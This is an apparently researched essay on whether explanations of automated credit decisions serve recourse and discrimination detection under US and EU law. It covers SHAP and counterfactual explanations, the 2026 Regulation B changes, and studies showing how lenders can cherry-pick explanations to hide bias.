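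The first purpose is to deter discrimination. According to the legislative history that Shanklin and colleagues quote, lenders will "effectively be discouraged from discriminatory practices" only if they know they must explain their decisions. A loan officer who turns women away because they are women would have to admit it in writing or invent another reason. Deterrence therefore depends on the reasons being accurate, because a lender that could safely give a harmless-sounding false reason would have little to fear.

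This prediction about how lenders behave is difficult to test. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, in the same amendments that extended the Act from sex and marital status to race, religion, national origin and age. If discrimination fell afterwards, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the notices from that of the broader ban. The duty also applies nationwide, so there is no obvious comparison group of lenders. An experiment could have loan officers decide the same applications with and without having to give reasons, but it would test only decisions that people make themselves.

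The theory fits a prejudiced loan officer better than a model. A model does not change its output because someone will have to explain it, so the notice can deter only the people who build or choose the model. It might well stop them from using race as an input, because race would then appear on notices. It is less likely to deter them from using a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic. If length of residence tracks race, the notice will list length of residence, and both the applicant and the lender may have no reason to suspect discrimination.

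Each notice also reaches only one person, so finding a pattern means comparing the reasons given to many people. A CFPB rule of May 2026, summarised in the agency's *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so regulators have lost one way to make that comparison for those loans.

### When the reason is age

Cheon and colleagues invented a lending model that approves only people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000. An explanation of its refusals can serve one of the three purposes without serving another. The table shows what refused applicants would learn from two kinds of explanation. The SHAP scores assume that the method fills in a missing fact with a random draw from the dataset.

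| Refused applicant | SHAP score for age | SHAP score for savings | Features with a responsiveness score above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, low savings | +0.13 | −0.38 | Savings |
| Aged 65, low savings | −0.13 | −0.13 | None |
| Aged 65, high savings | −0.41 | +0.16 | None |

For the 45-year-old, both methods point to savings, which is the right advice. For the 65-year-old with high savings, SHAP identifies age as the only factor that counted against her. A list built for recourse leaves out age because applicants can't change it. That list is empty for everyone aged 60 or over, so the people with the strongest grounds for complaint would learn the least from it.

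Whether the model is lawful depends on details in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. Age is a protected characteristic, but a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound" may use it as long as the system treats people aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger people. A loan officer relying on her own judgement may use age only to assess something else about the applicant, such as whether his income will last until the loan ends.

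The invented model breaks the rule for people aged 62 or over, because it rejects them even when they have savings that would get a younger person approved. The rule forbids counting age against anyone in this group, even if the model predicts repayment accurately. In the invented data, 75% of people under 60 with high savings repaid, compared with 25% of older people with high savings.

The CFPB gives the example that a lender using a judgemental system may not reject an applicant because he is 60. A statistically sound scoring system, however, may count that age against him. The word "age" on a notice is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. An examiner also needs to know how old the applicant is, what kind of system rejected him and whether his age helped or hurt his application. Of all this information, the notice has to include only the word "age".

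In this case, the law settles the conflict between recourse and detection. Age was a principal reason for refusing the 65-year-old, so the lender must name it, even though it is useless as advice. Listing only responsive features would omit that reason. The lender could still help applicants by adding a second list of changes that would improve their chances. The official comments on notices do not forbid this, and keeping the two lists separate would stop applicants from mistaking the advice for the reasons.

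Cheon and colleagues propose alerting developers or regulators when a person has no recourse. This could be a further safeguard, as long as the lender still sent the notice. It would work for the invented model, since every applicant aged 60 or over would trigger an alert.

But alerts about missing recourse don't reliably identify discrimination. Many refused applicants in the tests on home-equity credit had no recourse, and a regulator alerted to those cases would still have to find out which features were responsible and whether they were legally protected. Some discriminatory models would trigger no alerts. Suppose a model required savings of 60,000 from people under 60 and 120,000 from everyone else. Every refused applicant could qualify by saving more, and savings would correctly appear on every list. An examiner would have to compare people of different ages with the same savings to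 see the double standard.

### When two factors count only together

The 65-year-old needed a list that reflected the model's reasons, but fidelity alone doesn't determine what goes on such a list. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. The method groups related inputs into factors an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among the factors. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

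In Shanklin and colleagues' example, an applicant's risk score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so a higher score is worse. A late payment record adds 3 to the score and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and high use of available credit add 4, but only when they occur together. Shapley values split the 4 equally between those two factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
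|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other factors would lower the score more. If the applicant's score is 3.5 over the limit, reducing his use of credit would get him approved, while correcting only one of the named factors would not. If the lender has the wrong figure for his use of credit, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

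Ranking the factors by the last column would fix this notice but make others worse. In the earlier credit model, a missed payment and a debt in collection together added no more to the score than either did alone. This ranking would put both at the bottom, although they account for most of the score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are a reason against using the Shapley ranking in some cases, but that these purposes don't provide a rule to replace it.

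The lender in the example could avoid the problem by giving all four reasons, a number the CFPB considers helpful. But if there were more factors, it would have to leave some out.

The choice also affects whether a notice can reveal discrimination. Suppose the penalty of 4 applied to people with short credit histories only if they lived in certain ZIP codes, which can be a proxy for race. The Shapley method would give ZIP code a share of 2 and leave it off a two-reason notice, even though the applicant would have had a much lower risk score at a different address. The other ranking would serve both the applicant and the examiner better, whereas their interests conflicted in the invented age model.

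The attributions also depend on the reference profile. If the approved person in the comparison lives in the same ZIP code as the applicant, none of the difference in their scores is attributed to ZIP code. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain where the applicant fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this, but their illustration uses a profile that is better than most people's on every factor. Compared with such a profile, an applicant may appear to fall short because of traits that many approved customers share. Neither choice guarantees that a proxy feature will appear in the explanation.

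### What counts as discrimination after the 2026 rule

What an examiner needs from an explanation depends on what the law forbids. Until July 2026, Regulation B covered two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it. Under Regulation B's effects test, such a rule could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

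The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for the test. The ban on disparate treatment and the duty to send notices remain.

The CFPB's argument for the change is mainly about the law's wording. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. When the Supreme Court found that other laws covered disparate impact, it relied heavily on phrases about the effects of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The CFPB found no such phrase in the Act. It acknowledged that, according to a 1976 Senate report, courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, but it gave the text more weight. It also worried that lenders who feared liability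 for unequal outcomes might take race into account to prevent those outcomes.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers, reads the phrase "on the basis of" differently. It argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the phrase when it first recognised disparate impact in 1971. Congress had that decision in mind when it wrote the Act, and later amended the Act several times without removing the effects test. The CFPB replies that the 1971 decision used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the phrase carries no special meaning. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does, but the CFPB says they did so with little analysis, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions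 on other grounds.

Many commenters on the proposal said that disparate impact was especially important for AI models, since intentional discrimination is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that neutral policies would still be unlawful if lenders used them as proxies or pretexts. It added that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and so hold back models that might expand access to credit. It also said that, in any case, the limits of the law were for Congress to decide.

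The new text covers proxies only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". This changes what an explanation has to help an examiner find:

| What the examiner suspects | Regulation B before 21 July 2026 | Regulation B now | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses race as an input | Unlawful | Unlawful | A full list of inputs |
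| The bank chose ZIP code as a stand-in for race | Unlawful | Unlawful | ZIP code's influence on decisions, and records of why the bank chose it |
| ZIP code lowers approvals for black applicants, though nobody intended this | Unlawful without a sufficient business need | Not covered | ZIP code's influence, approval rates by race, and results from alternative models |

An accurate explanation can show that a model relies heavily on ZIP code. That was a large part of what an examiner needed for the effects test, because she could then check whether the bank could do without ZIP code. To prove disparate treatment, she also has to show why someone put ZIP code into the model or kept it there. She can use the explanation to identify which decisions to ask about, but attribution scores don't contain the reasons for those decisions, so she would have to look at design documents, emails and the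 alternatives the bank rejected.

Machine learning widens this gap. A model can combine several harmless-looking inputs into a close substitute for race without anyone planning it. The bank didn't intend to discriminate if nobody knew this was happening. Its intent is less clear if its own tests revealed the substitute and it kept the model because it was profitable, since knowing about an effect is different from intending it. A bank worried about that question might prefer not to run the tests.

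The CFPB chose not to resolve such doubts. Lenders asked it to confirm that they could still estimate their applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, but it declined to add this to the rule. Others asked it to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, and it left that to the courts. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that lenders will face claims only where evidence such as emails shows intentional bias. This goes further than the CFPB's explanation, which leaves open how much courts can infer from statistics.

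### Other laws and the challenge in court

Banks still have reasons to look for unequal effects. NCLC points out that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity lines of credit and other loans secured by a home. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. The federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but repealing it would not overturn that ruling.

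For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the answer depends on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A lender could therefore be open to challenge over a model's effects when it uses the model for home equity loans, but not when it uses the same model for car loans in a state without such a law. A national bank that uses one model for both will probably keep testing for unequal effects, as some industry representatives told the CFPB in their comments on the rule.

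The rule may not survive a legal challenge. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that two non-profit groups and two consultancies sued on 27 May in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. They argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the Act and beyond the CFPB's authority, and dispute the appointment of the agency's acting director. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS does statistical analyses for banks and public bodies, and SolasAI develops software.

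The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, so the rule took effect in July. Consumer Finance Monitor later reported that the two sides would finish their written arguments on 12 January 2027 and that the court had not scheduled a hearing. If the plaintiffs win, examiners may again need explanations that reveal unintended effects. Even if they lose, a court hearing a private claim could interpret the Act differently from the CFPB, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law.

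### Explanations under EU law

The EU gives people broader rights to an explanation but, like the US, leaves open much of how decisions should be explained. Its data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects. People subject to them can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, so lawyers have long argued about whether that right exists.

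The EU Court of Justice settled part of this argument in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to process her data. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

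This goes beyond what a US lender must disclose in a notice, which doesn't include how a factor affected the decision or what would have changed it. It also gives someone other than the applicant a way to examine a disputed model. However, the customer has to ask for the information, while a US lender must either give a refused applicant the reasons or tell her that she can request them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a person made the final decision. Under the EU's 2024 timetable, it applies from 2 August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

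Legal experts do not agree on which technical methods would satisfy such duties. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed experts in law and AI several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP scores and contrasting cases with a different outcome. The study drew on nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and had mixed views on whether they complied with the GDPR. They also said that a lender and an applicant may want different things from an explanation.

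State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied, but they found that the experts' judgments depended closely on whether an explanation would let people exercise their rights, such as contesting the decision. The study had few participants, all chosen by the researchers, so it cannot show how courts would rule. Still, these experts judged explanations largely by whether people could use them to challenge the lender, and a person can hardly do that with a false account of why she was refused.

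## Whether explanations let people detect discrimination

An applicant who suspects discrimination can rarely see how the lender treated anyone else. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that people struggle to tell whether an opaque system has discriminated against them. A fair-lending examiner can compare many decisions but can't investigate every bank in depth, so an explanation is useful to her if it helps her better choose where to look.

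### Detection as a decision

Guo and colleagues' framework for medical decisions also fits the examiner's decision. The unknown state is whether a bank's model discriminates, her action is to investigate or not, and the explanation is one signal among several. If she leaves a discriminatory bank alone, it goes on refusing people it should approve. If she investigates a bank whose model doesn't discriminate, she wastes her time and the bank's, and may discourage it from using a model that would have widened access to credit.

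Suppose she scores the harm of a missed case at 4 and of a false alarm at 1. If investigations always find the truth, she should investigate whenever the chance of discrimination is above 20%. Suppose 10 banks in every 100 discriminate, and a warning sign, such as heavy reliance on postcode, appears in the explanations from 6 of those 10 banks and 18 of the other 90.

| Policy | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
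|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate no bank | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Investigate every bank | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Investigate banks with a warning sign | 4 | 18 | 34 |

The warning signs reduce her cost from 40 to 34. But suppose the discriminatory banks can choose between several explanations, and only 2 of the 10 give one with a warning sign. Following the signs would then raise her cost to 50, so she would do better to ignore them.

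The evidence someone checking for discrimination needs depends on the kind they suspect. To find out whether a model uses a protected characteristic, they can change that characteristic in an application, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. To show that the model uses a proxy, they need to know that it relies on some input and that this input correlates with the protected characteristic. A feature attribution can show the reliance but usually not the correlation. They can detect unequal outcomes by comparing approval rates across groups, without an explanation of the model.

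Sometimes the cause of discrimination lies outside the model. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, a model trained on that definition will put them at a disadvantage, even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. An accurate explanation would show how the model predicts lateness, but not why the company chose to predict it.

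### A model that reads only a postcode

Suppose a bank's model uses a single input, a score for the applicant's postcode, and approves everyone whose score is high enough. It approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of the 1,000 in group B, so group B's approval rate is 0.67 times group A's. US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and lenders often use the same measure.

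Group membership is not an input to the model, so standard SHAP gives it an attribution of zero for every applicant. All 1,000 refused applicants would receive a letter giving the same accurate reason, their postcode. An examiner would find no difference between the groups by reading the letters, so she would have to count the refusals in each group.

Some versions of SHAP would give group membership an attribution. They estimate a missing input from the ones that remain, so they use an applicant's group to estimate his postcode. The approval rate is 0.5 overall, 0.4 for group B and 0 for people with low postcode scores. For a refused applicant in group B, learning his group first lowers the expected approval rate by 0.1, while learning it after his postcode changes nothing. SHAP averages the two effects, so group membership gets an attribution of −0.05 and the postcode gets the remaining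 −0.45. These attributions reveal a link to the group, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model uses group membership as an input. Calculating them also requires data on each applicant's group, and anyone who has those data can compare the approval rates directly.

An explanation is more useful for finding the source of a gap already visible in the statistics. Once the examiner knows that the model relies on postcodes, she can compare the two groups at each score. She will find that the model treats them identically, so the whole gap comes from where people live. The source is obvious when a model has one input, but an explanation could save her weeks of work on a model with several hundred. She would still need repayment records to judge whether postcodes predict default well enough to justify their effect.

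Group statistics can also miss discrimination that an explanation would reveal. Suppose another bank ranks applicants by postcode score and approves the top half of each group, so the approval ratio is 1.0. Scores in group A are generally higher, so some of its members are refused with scores that would have got them approved in group B. The examiner can discover this by changing only the group on an application.

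As these two models illustrate, a low attribution for a protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes between groups. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) warn of this in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, and found that some of the 175 articles they reviewed had treated a low attribution as a guarantee of equal outcomes.

Deck and colleagues sorted the claims in the articles they reviewed into seven types, including that explanations help people report unfairness, trace its sources, reduce it and judge it for themselves. Another is that explanations make a system seem fairer, which could appeal to a lender whether or not its system is fair. They found many of the claims vague and poorly matched to what explanation methods can do. They ask researchers to state which method they mean, which kind of fairness it serves, how it does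 so and who benefits.

Explanations can themselves also be unfair. Deck and colleagues cite research on explanations that are less faithful to the model for some groups than for others. A surrogate that agrees with a bank's model for 90% of applicants might agree for 95% of group A and only 85% of group B, so the examiner would have less reliable information about group B, the people she most needs to protect. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that this kind of fairness deserves separate study. It also says that methods that explain a trained model without access to its inner workings cannot reliably certify that the model is fair.

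### Experiments on recognising bias

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to judge predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers trained two versions of a model on the Florida records behind the controversy over COMPAS, with race as an input. In one version, being African American raised a defendant's predicted risk. For the other, they adjusted the data to remove most of that effect. Each participant saw one version and one style of explanation.

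| Style | What participants learned | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly the model weighs each feature | Global |
| Demographic | How often people in each category, such as an age band, had the predicted outcome | Global |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to one feature would reverse this prediction | Local |
| Case-based | What happened to matching or similar people in the data | Local |

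Participants rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. For two of them, changing the defendant's race could reverse the prediction. Dodge and colleagues call this disparate impact, although in lending law it would be closer to disparate treatment.

People rated predictions for affected defendants as less fair than those for unaffected defendants, and the biased model as less fair than the adjusted one. Local explanations made the difference between the two groups of defendants more noticeable than global ones did. The evidence was strongest for the contrast between the sensitivity and input-influence styles (*p* = 0.02).

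Sensitivity explanations exposed the problem best, but only to people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair. The ratings therefore reflected people's values as well as what they had noticed. This is less of a difficulty for an examiner, because the law specifies which characteristics a lender may not use.

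She would have more difficulty finding the right cases. Race could reverse the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 defendants in the test data, all of them close to the model's cut-off. Dodge and colleagues deliberately showed participants more of these cases than a random sample would have contained. Six cases drawn at random would have had about a 13% chance of including one, and a 90% chance would have required about 100 cases. The explanation style that best exposed unfairness in a chosen case could therefore be a poor way to search for it, whereas a list of the model's weights would have shown its use of race immediately.

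*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) studied lending decisions using real loans from the website Prosper. The researchers invented a gender for each borrower, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time. One model used the borrower's gender. Another instead used the borrower's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

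Each of the 350 participants judged ten applications with the help of one of these models. In each set of ten, the model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, the same ratio as the postcode model. Some participants also saw a chart showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

After the first ten applications, all participants learned that the model had favoured men and that its approval ratio was below 0.8. Some participants who had worked with the university model also saw how strongly each university was linked to gender. Everyone then judged ten more applications. In the table, a dagger marks changes the researchers counted as statistically significant.

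| What changed | Rating of the model's fairness (five-point scale) | People citing unfairness as a reason to disagree | Ratio of women's to men's approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added, model reads gender | −0.89† | +33 points† | −0.13† |
| Explanations added, model reads university | +0.11 | −3 points | −0.10† |
| University model, no explanations: told of the bias | −0.21 | +4 points | +0.04 |
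| University model, no explanations: told of the bias and the link | −0.42† | +16 points† | +0.06 |
| University model, with explanations: told of the bias | −0.43† | +3 points | +0.10† |
| University model, with explanations: told of the bias and the link | −0.66† | +22 points† | +0.16† |

Explanations helped people recognise bias when the model used gender but not when it used university. In both cases, they made people's decisions less equal. With explanations, people approved women 13 percentage points less often when the model used gender and 7 points less often when it used university.

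Some participants seem to have adopted the model's reasons. One justified a prediction of late payment by writing, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Another participant knew that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

Telling people about both the bias and the link helped them recognise unfairness with or without explanations, but it made their decisions significantly more equal only when they had explanations. Even then, the approval ratio was not significantly better than for people with neither explanations nor disclosures. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations. For the model that read gender, disclosing the bias to people with explanations raised their approval rate for women by 8 points, but the change in the ratio was not significant.

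Whether these explanations succeeded depends on the end goal. Women in the invented data did repay less often, so people became more accurate when they followed the biased model. Explanations raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the gender model and 2 for the university model, so a bank that judged the explanations only by accuracy would have counted them as an improvement.

Participants had little chance of detecting the bias from the outcomes. If men and women had each had a 50% chance of approval, groups of five would still have differed by at least one approval about three-quarters of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of 200 approvals. Nobody had asked the participants to look for bias in the first ten applications. A trained examiner with a full set of decisions would have much better evidence and would know what to look for.

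Goyal and colleagues also describe two related experiments. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people considered a model less fair when explanations highlighted protected features, and that this perception was associated with more overrides, including overrides that made the outcome less fair. Wang and colleagues studied bidding in rental housing markets and found that explanations led to more unfair decisions, even after people stopped receiving the model's help.

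Recognising unfairness, correcting it and choosing which lenders to investigate are different tasks. To test the last directly, researchers could give examiners a set of models, some known to discriminate, along with approval rates for each demographic group. Half the examiners would also get explanations. The researchers would then compare missed cases and false alarms in the two halves to see whether explanations reduced the total harm from these errors.

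### Tests of lending tools

*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that lenders' efforts to prevent illegal discrimination tend to concentrate on a model's outcomes. Lenders try to reduce unequal outcomes as well as find them, and the traditional method for reducing them uses a kind of explanation. Analysts identify the inputs that contribute most to a gap between groups, remove or adjust them, and check whether the gap shrinks without much loss of accuracy.

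The US non-profit FinRegLab tested this approach in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). The short paper by Blattner and colleagues presents part of the same project. The researchers built four models for approving credit cards, ranging from a logistic regression with more than forty features to a neural network with several hundred.

Some diagnostic tools could identify the relevant features, but adjusting a few features made the models less accurate and improved fairness little or not at all.

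Automated methods that generated many alternative models did better. One trains a model both to predict accurately and to keep gaps between groups small. Another uses a second model to detect disparities in each new version and feeds the results back into training. These methods gave lenders a choice of models with larger gains in fairness and smaller losses in accuracy. FinRegLab suggests they worked better because they took more features into account. If a bank removes postcodes from a model with hundreds of inputs, the model may pick up much of the same information from rent and local spending.

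An explanation can correctly identify a source of unequal outcomes without giving a bank a good way to reduce them. To find a fairer model, the bank needs to measure the gap in outcomes and search among alternative models, and it may not need to understand any of them first.

The tests covered only some of the available methods, and the researchers built the models themselves. Automated methods also raise a legal question, because some use information about protected groups during training.

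### When the explainer has an interest in the result

A bank that explains a model to its own engineers wants them to find the faults, but it may not want an examiner to do so. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial. They argue that methods for explaining single decisions after the fact can work well in cooperative situations but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial ones.

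Their main reason is that one decision can have many plausible explanations, depending on the explanation method, its settings, the data it uses for comparison and the exact shape of the model. On a public dataset of German borrowers, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank can choose the most innocuous one, and nobody can easily prove that it should have chosen another.

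An explanation's fidelity to the model matters more here than when a loan officer uses an explanation from her own engineers. The engineers have good reason to fix a wrong explanation, and their errors are as likely to make the model look worse as better. But when a provider wants to avoid an investigation, errors are likely to favour it. In the earlier example, the examiner's warning signs became useless once most of the discriminatory banks could avoid showing them.

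An explanation with high fidelity to the model can still hide discrimination. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan. He truthfully tells her that she would have got it if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years, and she later follows this advice and gets a loan. But she would also have got the first loan if she had been a man. Bob hides this explanation, even though he says he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible and this one changes only her gender.

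Alice's explanation is accurate and useful to her, so it passes two of the tests researchers commonly apply. But it is too incomplete to help the examiner. The experts in Liao and colleagues' study rated completeness as much more important for auditing a model than for making a single decision.

Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's real criterion. The difficulty is that the provider can choose a criterion after seeing the results. In another of their examples, a woman earning €25,000 in a temporary job could have got a loan in either of these cases:

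- She was a man and earned €28,000.
- She earned €26,000, had a permanent job and was a year older.

The explanation involving gender changes two features, while the other changes three. A lender that prefers fewer changes should give the first. But if the lender measures the total size of the changes on a common scale, the second is slightly smaller, at 1.025 compared with 1.044. Both criteria are standard, so the lender can hide its use of gender by giving the second explanation and claiming that it had always preferred the smallest total change.

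Hinns and colleagues used a public dataset about people's incomes to test whether an auditor could catch a provider secretly avoiding explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The provider claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes, and the auditor could rerun its code. She found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but in the first 100 she found 8 explanations that broke the stated rule. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10 random cases would have about a 57% chance of finding at least one.

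An auditor without full access would have to look for explanations of suspiciously low quality. This did not work well either, because generating the explanations involved random choices that affected quality as much as the cherry-picking did. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive features had fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones.

Researchers have shown that a dishonest provider can manipulate a biased model's explanations to hide the bias, and Hinns and colleagues report that no method can rule this out in general.

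Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model has no single true reason for its decision, so an examiner cannot check whether she has received the correct explanation. She can still check specific claims. Bob can choose among many true answers to "Why did you refuse Alice?", but there is only one true answer to "Would you have approved her if she had been a man and nothing else had changed?", and the examiner can test it by running the model. The more precise her question, the less freedom Bob has. However, she has to know what to ask. In the postcode example, a question about group membership would produce a truthful but misleading "no".

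### Standard methods, independent access and outcome tests

Regulators could limit lenders' choice of explanations by prescribing the method. Hinns and colleagues recommend common standards for industries such as banking. These would fix the method, the ranking criterion and any random settings in advance, so a lender could no longer try several explanations and report the most convenient one. The CFPB's rules on denial notices let lenders choose among methods.

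If a regulator prescribed the explanation method, the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the same diabetes dataset, and the models agreed on 94% of their predictions. Yet SHAP could give quite different explanations for a prediction on which they agreed. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A bank with several equally accurate models could pick the one whose explanations looked best. The prescribed method might also miss the discrimination. If the regulator required only an attribution for each protected characteristic, the postcode model would get a perfect score.

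Letting an examiner run the model herself deals with more of these difficulties. Bordt and colleagues argue that she should then ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions. They admit that her tests may resemble explanation methods, but she designs and runs them, so the bank cannot choose the result. She might still want to read the bank's explanations, because a false one is evidence that something is wrong and may itself break the rules on denial notices.

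Besides running the model, the examiner would need a realistic set of applicants from each group to discover the gap in the postcode example, since invented applications would not show her where people live. She would also need time and technical skill, and lenders may object that she could expose trade secrets. Bordt and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out which legal requirements an examiner can check by running the model. Even with the source code and training data, she could not see alternatives that the bank had considered and deleted.

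Krishnan's alternative, outcome testing, is the simplest remedy and the hardest to evade by choosing a convenient explanation. But a gap in approval rates does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in their ability to repay. Equal rates do not rule it out either, as the bank with separate cut-offs for each group showed. Outcomes alone also cannot show why the bank chose an input, and that reason matters most where the law forbids only intentional discrimination.

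An examiner can reasonably start with outcomes, which are easy to check and cover every applicant. If she finds a gap in approval rates, she can use explanations she generates herself to find the input behind it, then ask for the documents in which the bank justified using that input. She should also test directly for the use of protected characteristics, even where approval rates are equal.

Outcome tests require knowing who belongs to which group, and lenders often have to estimate this. If the estimates were wrong for 20% of the people in each group of the postcode example, the measured approval rates would be 56% and 44%, and their ratio would be 0.79 instead of the true 0.67. An examiner might dismiss that gap as borderline, but an accurate explanation showing that the model relied entirely on postcodes would give her a good reason to investigate further.
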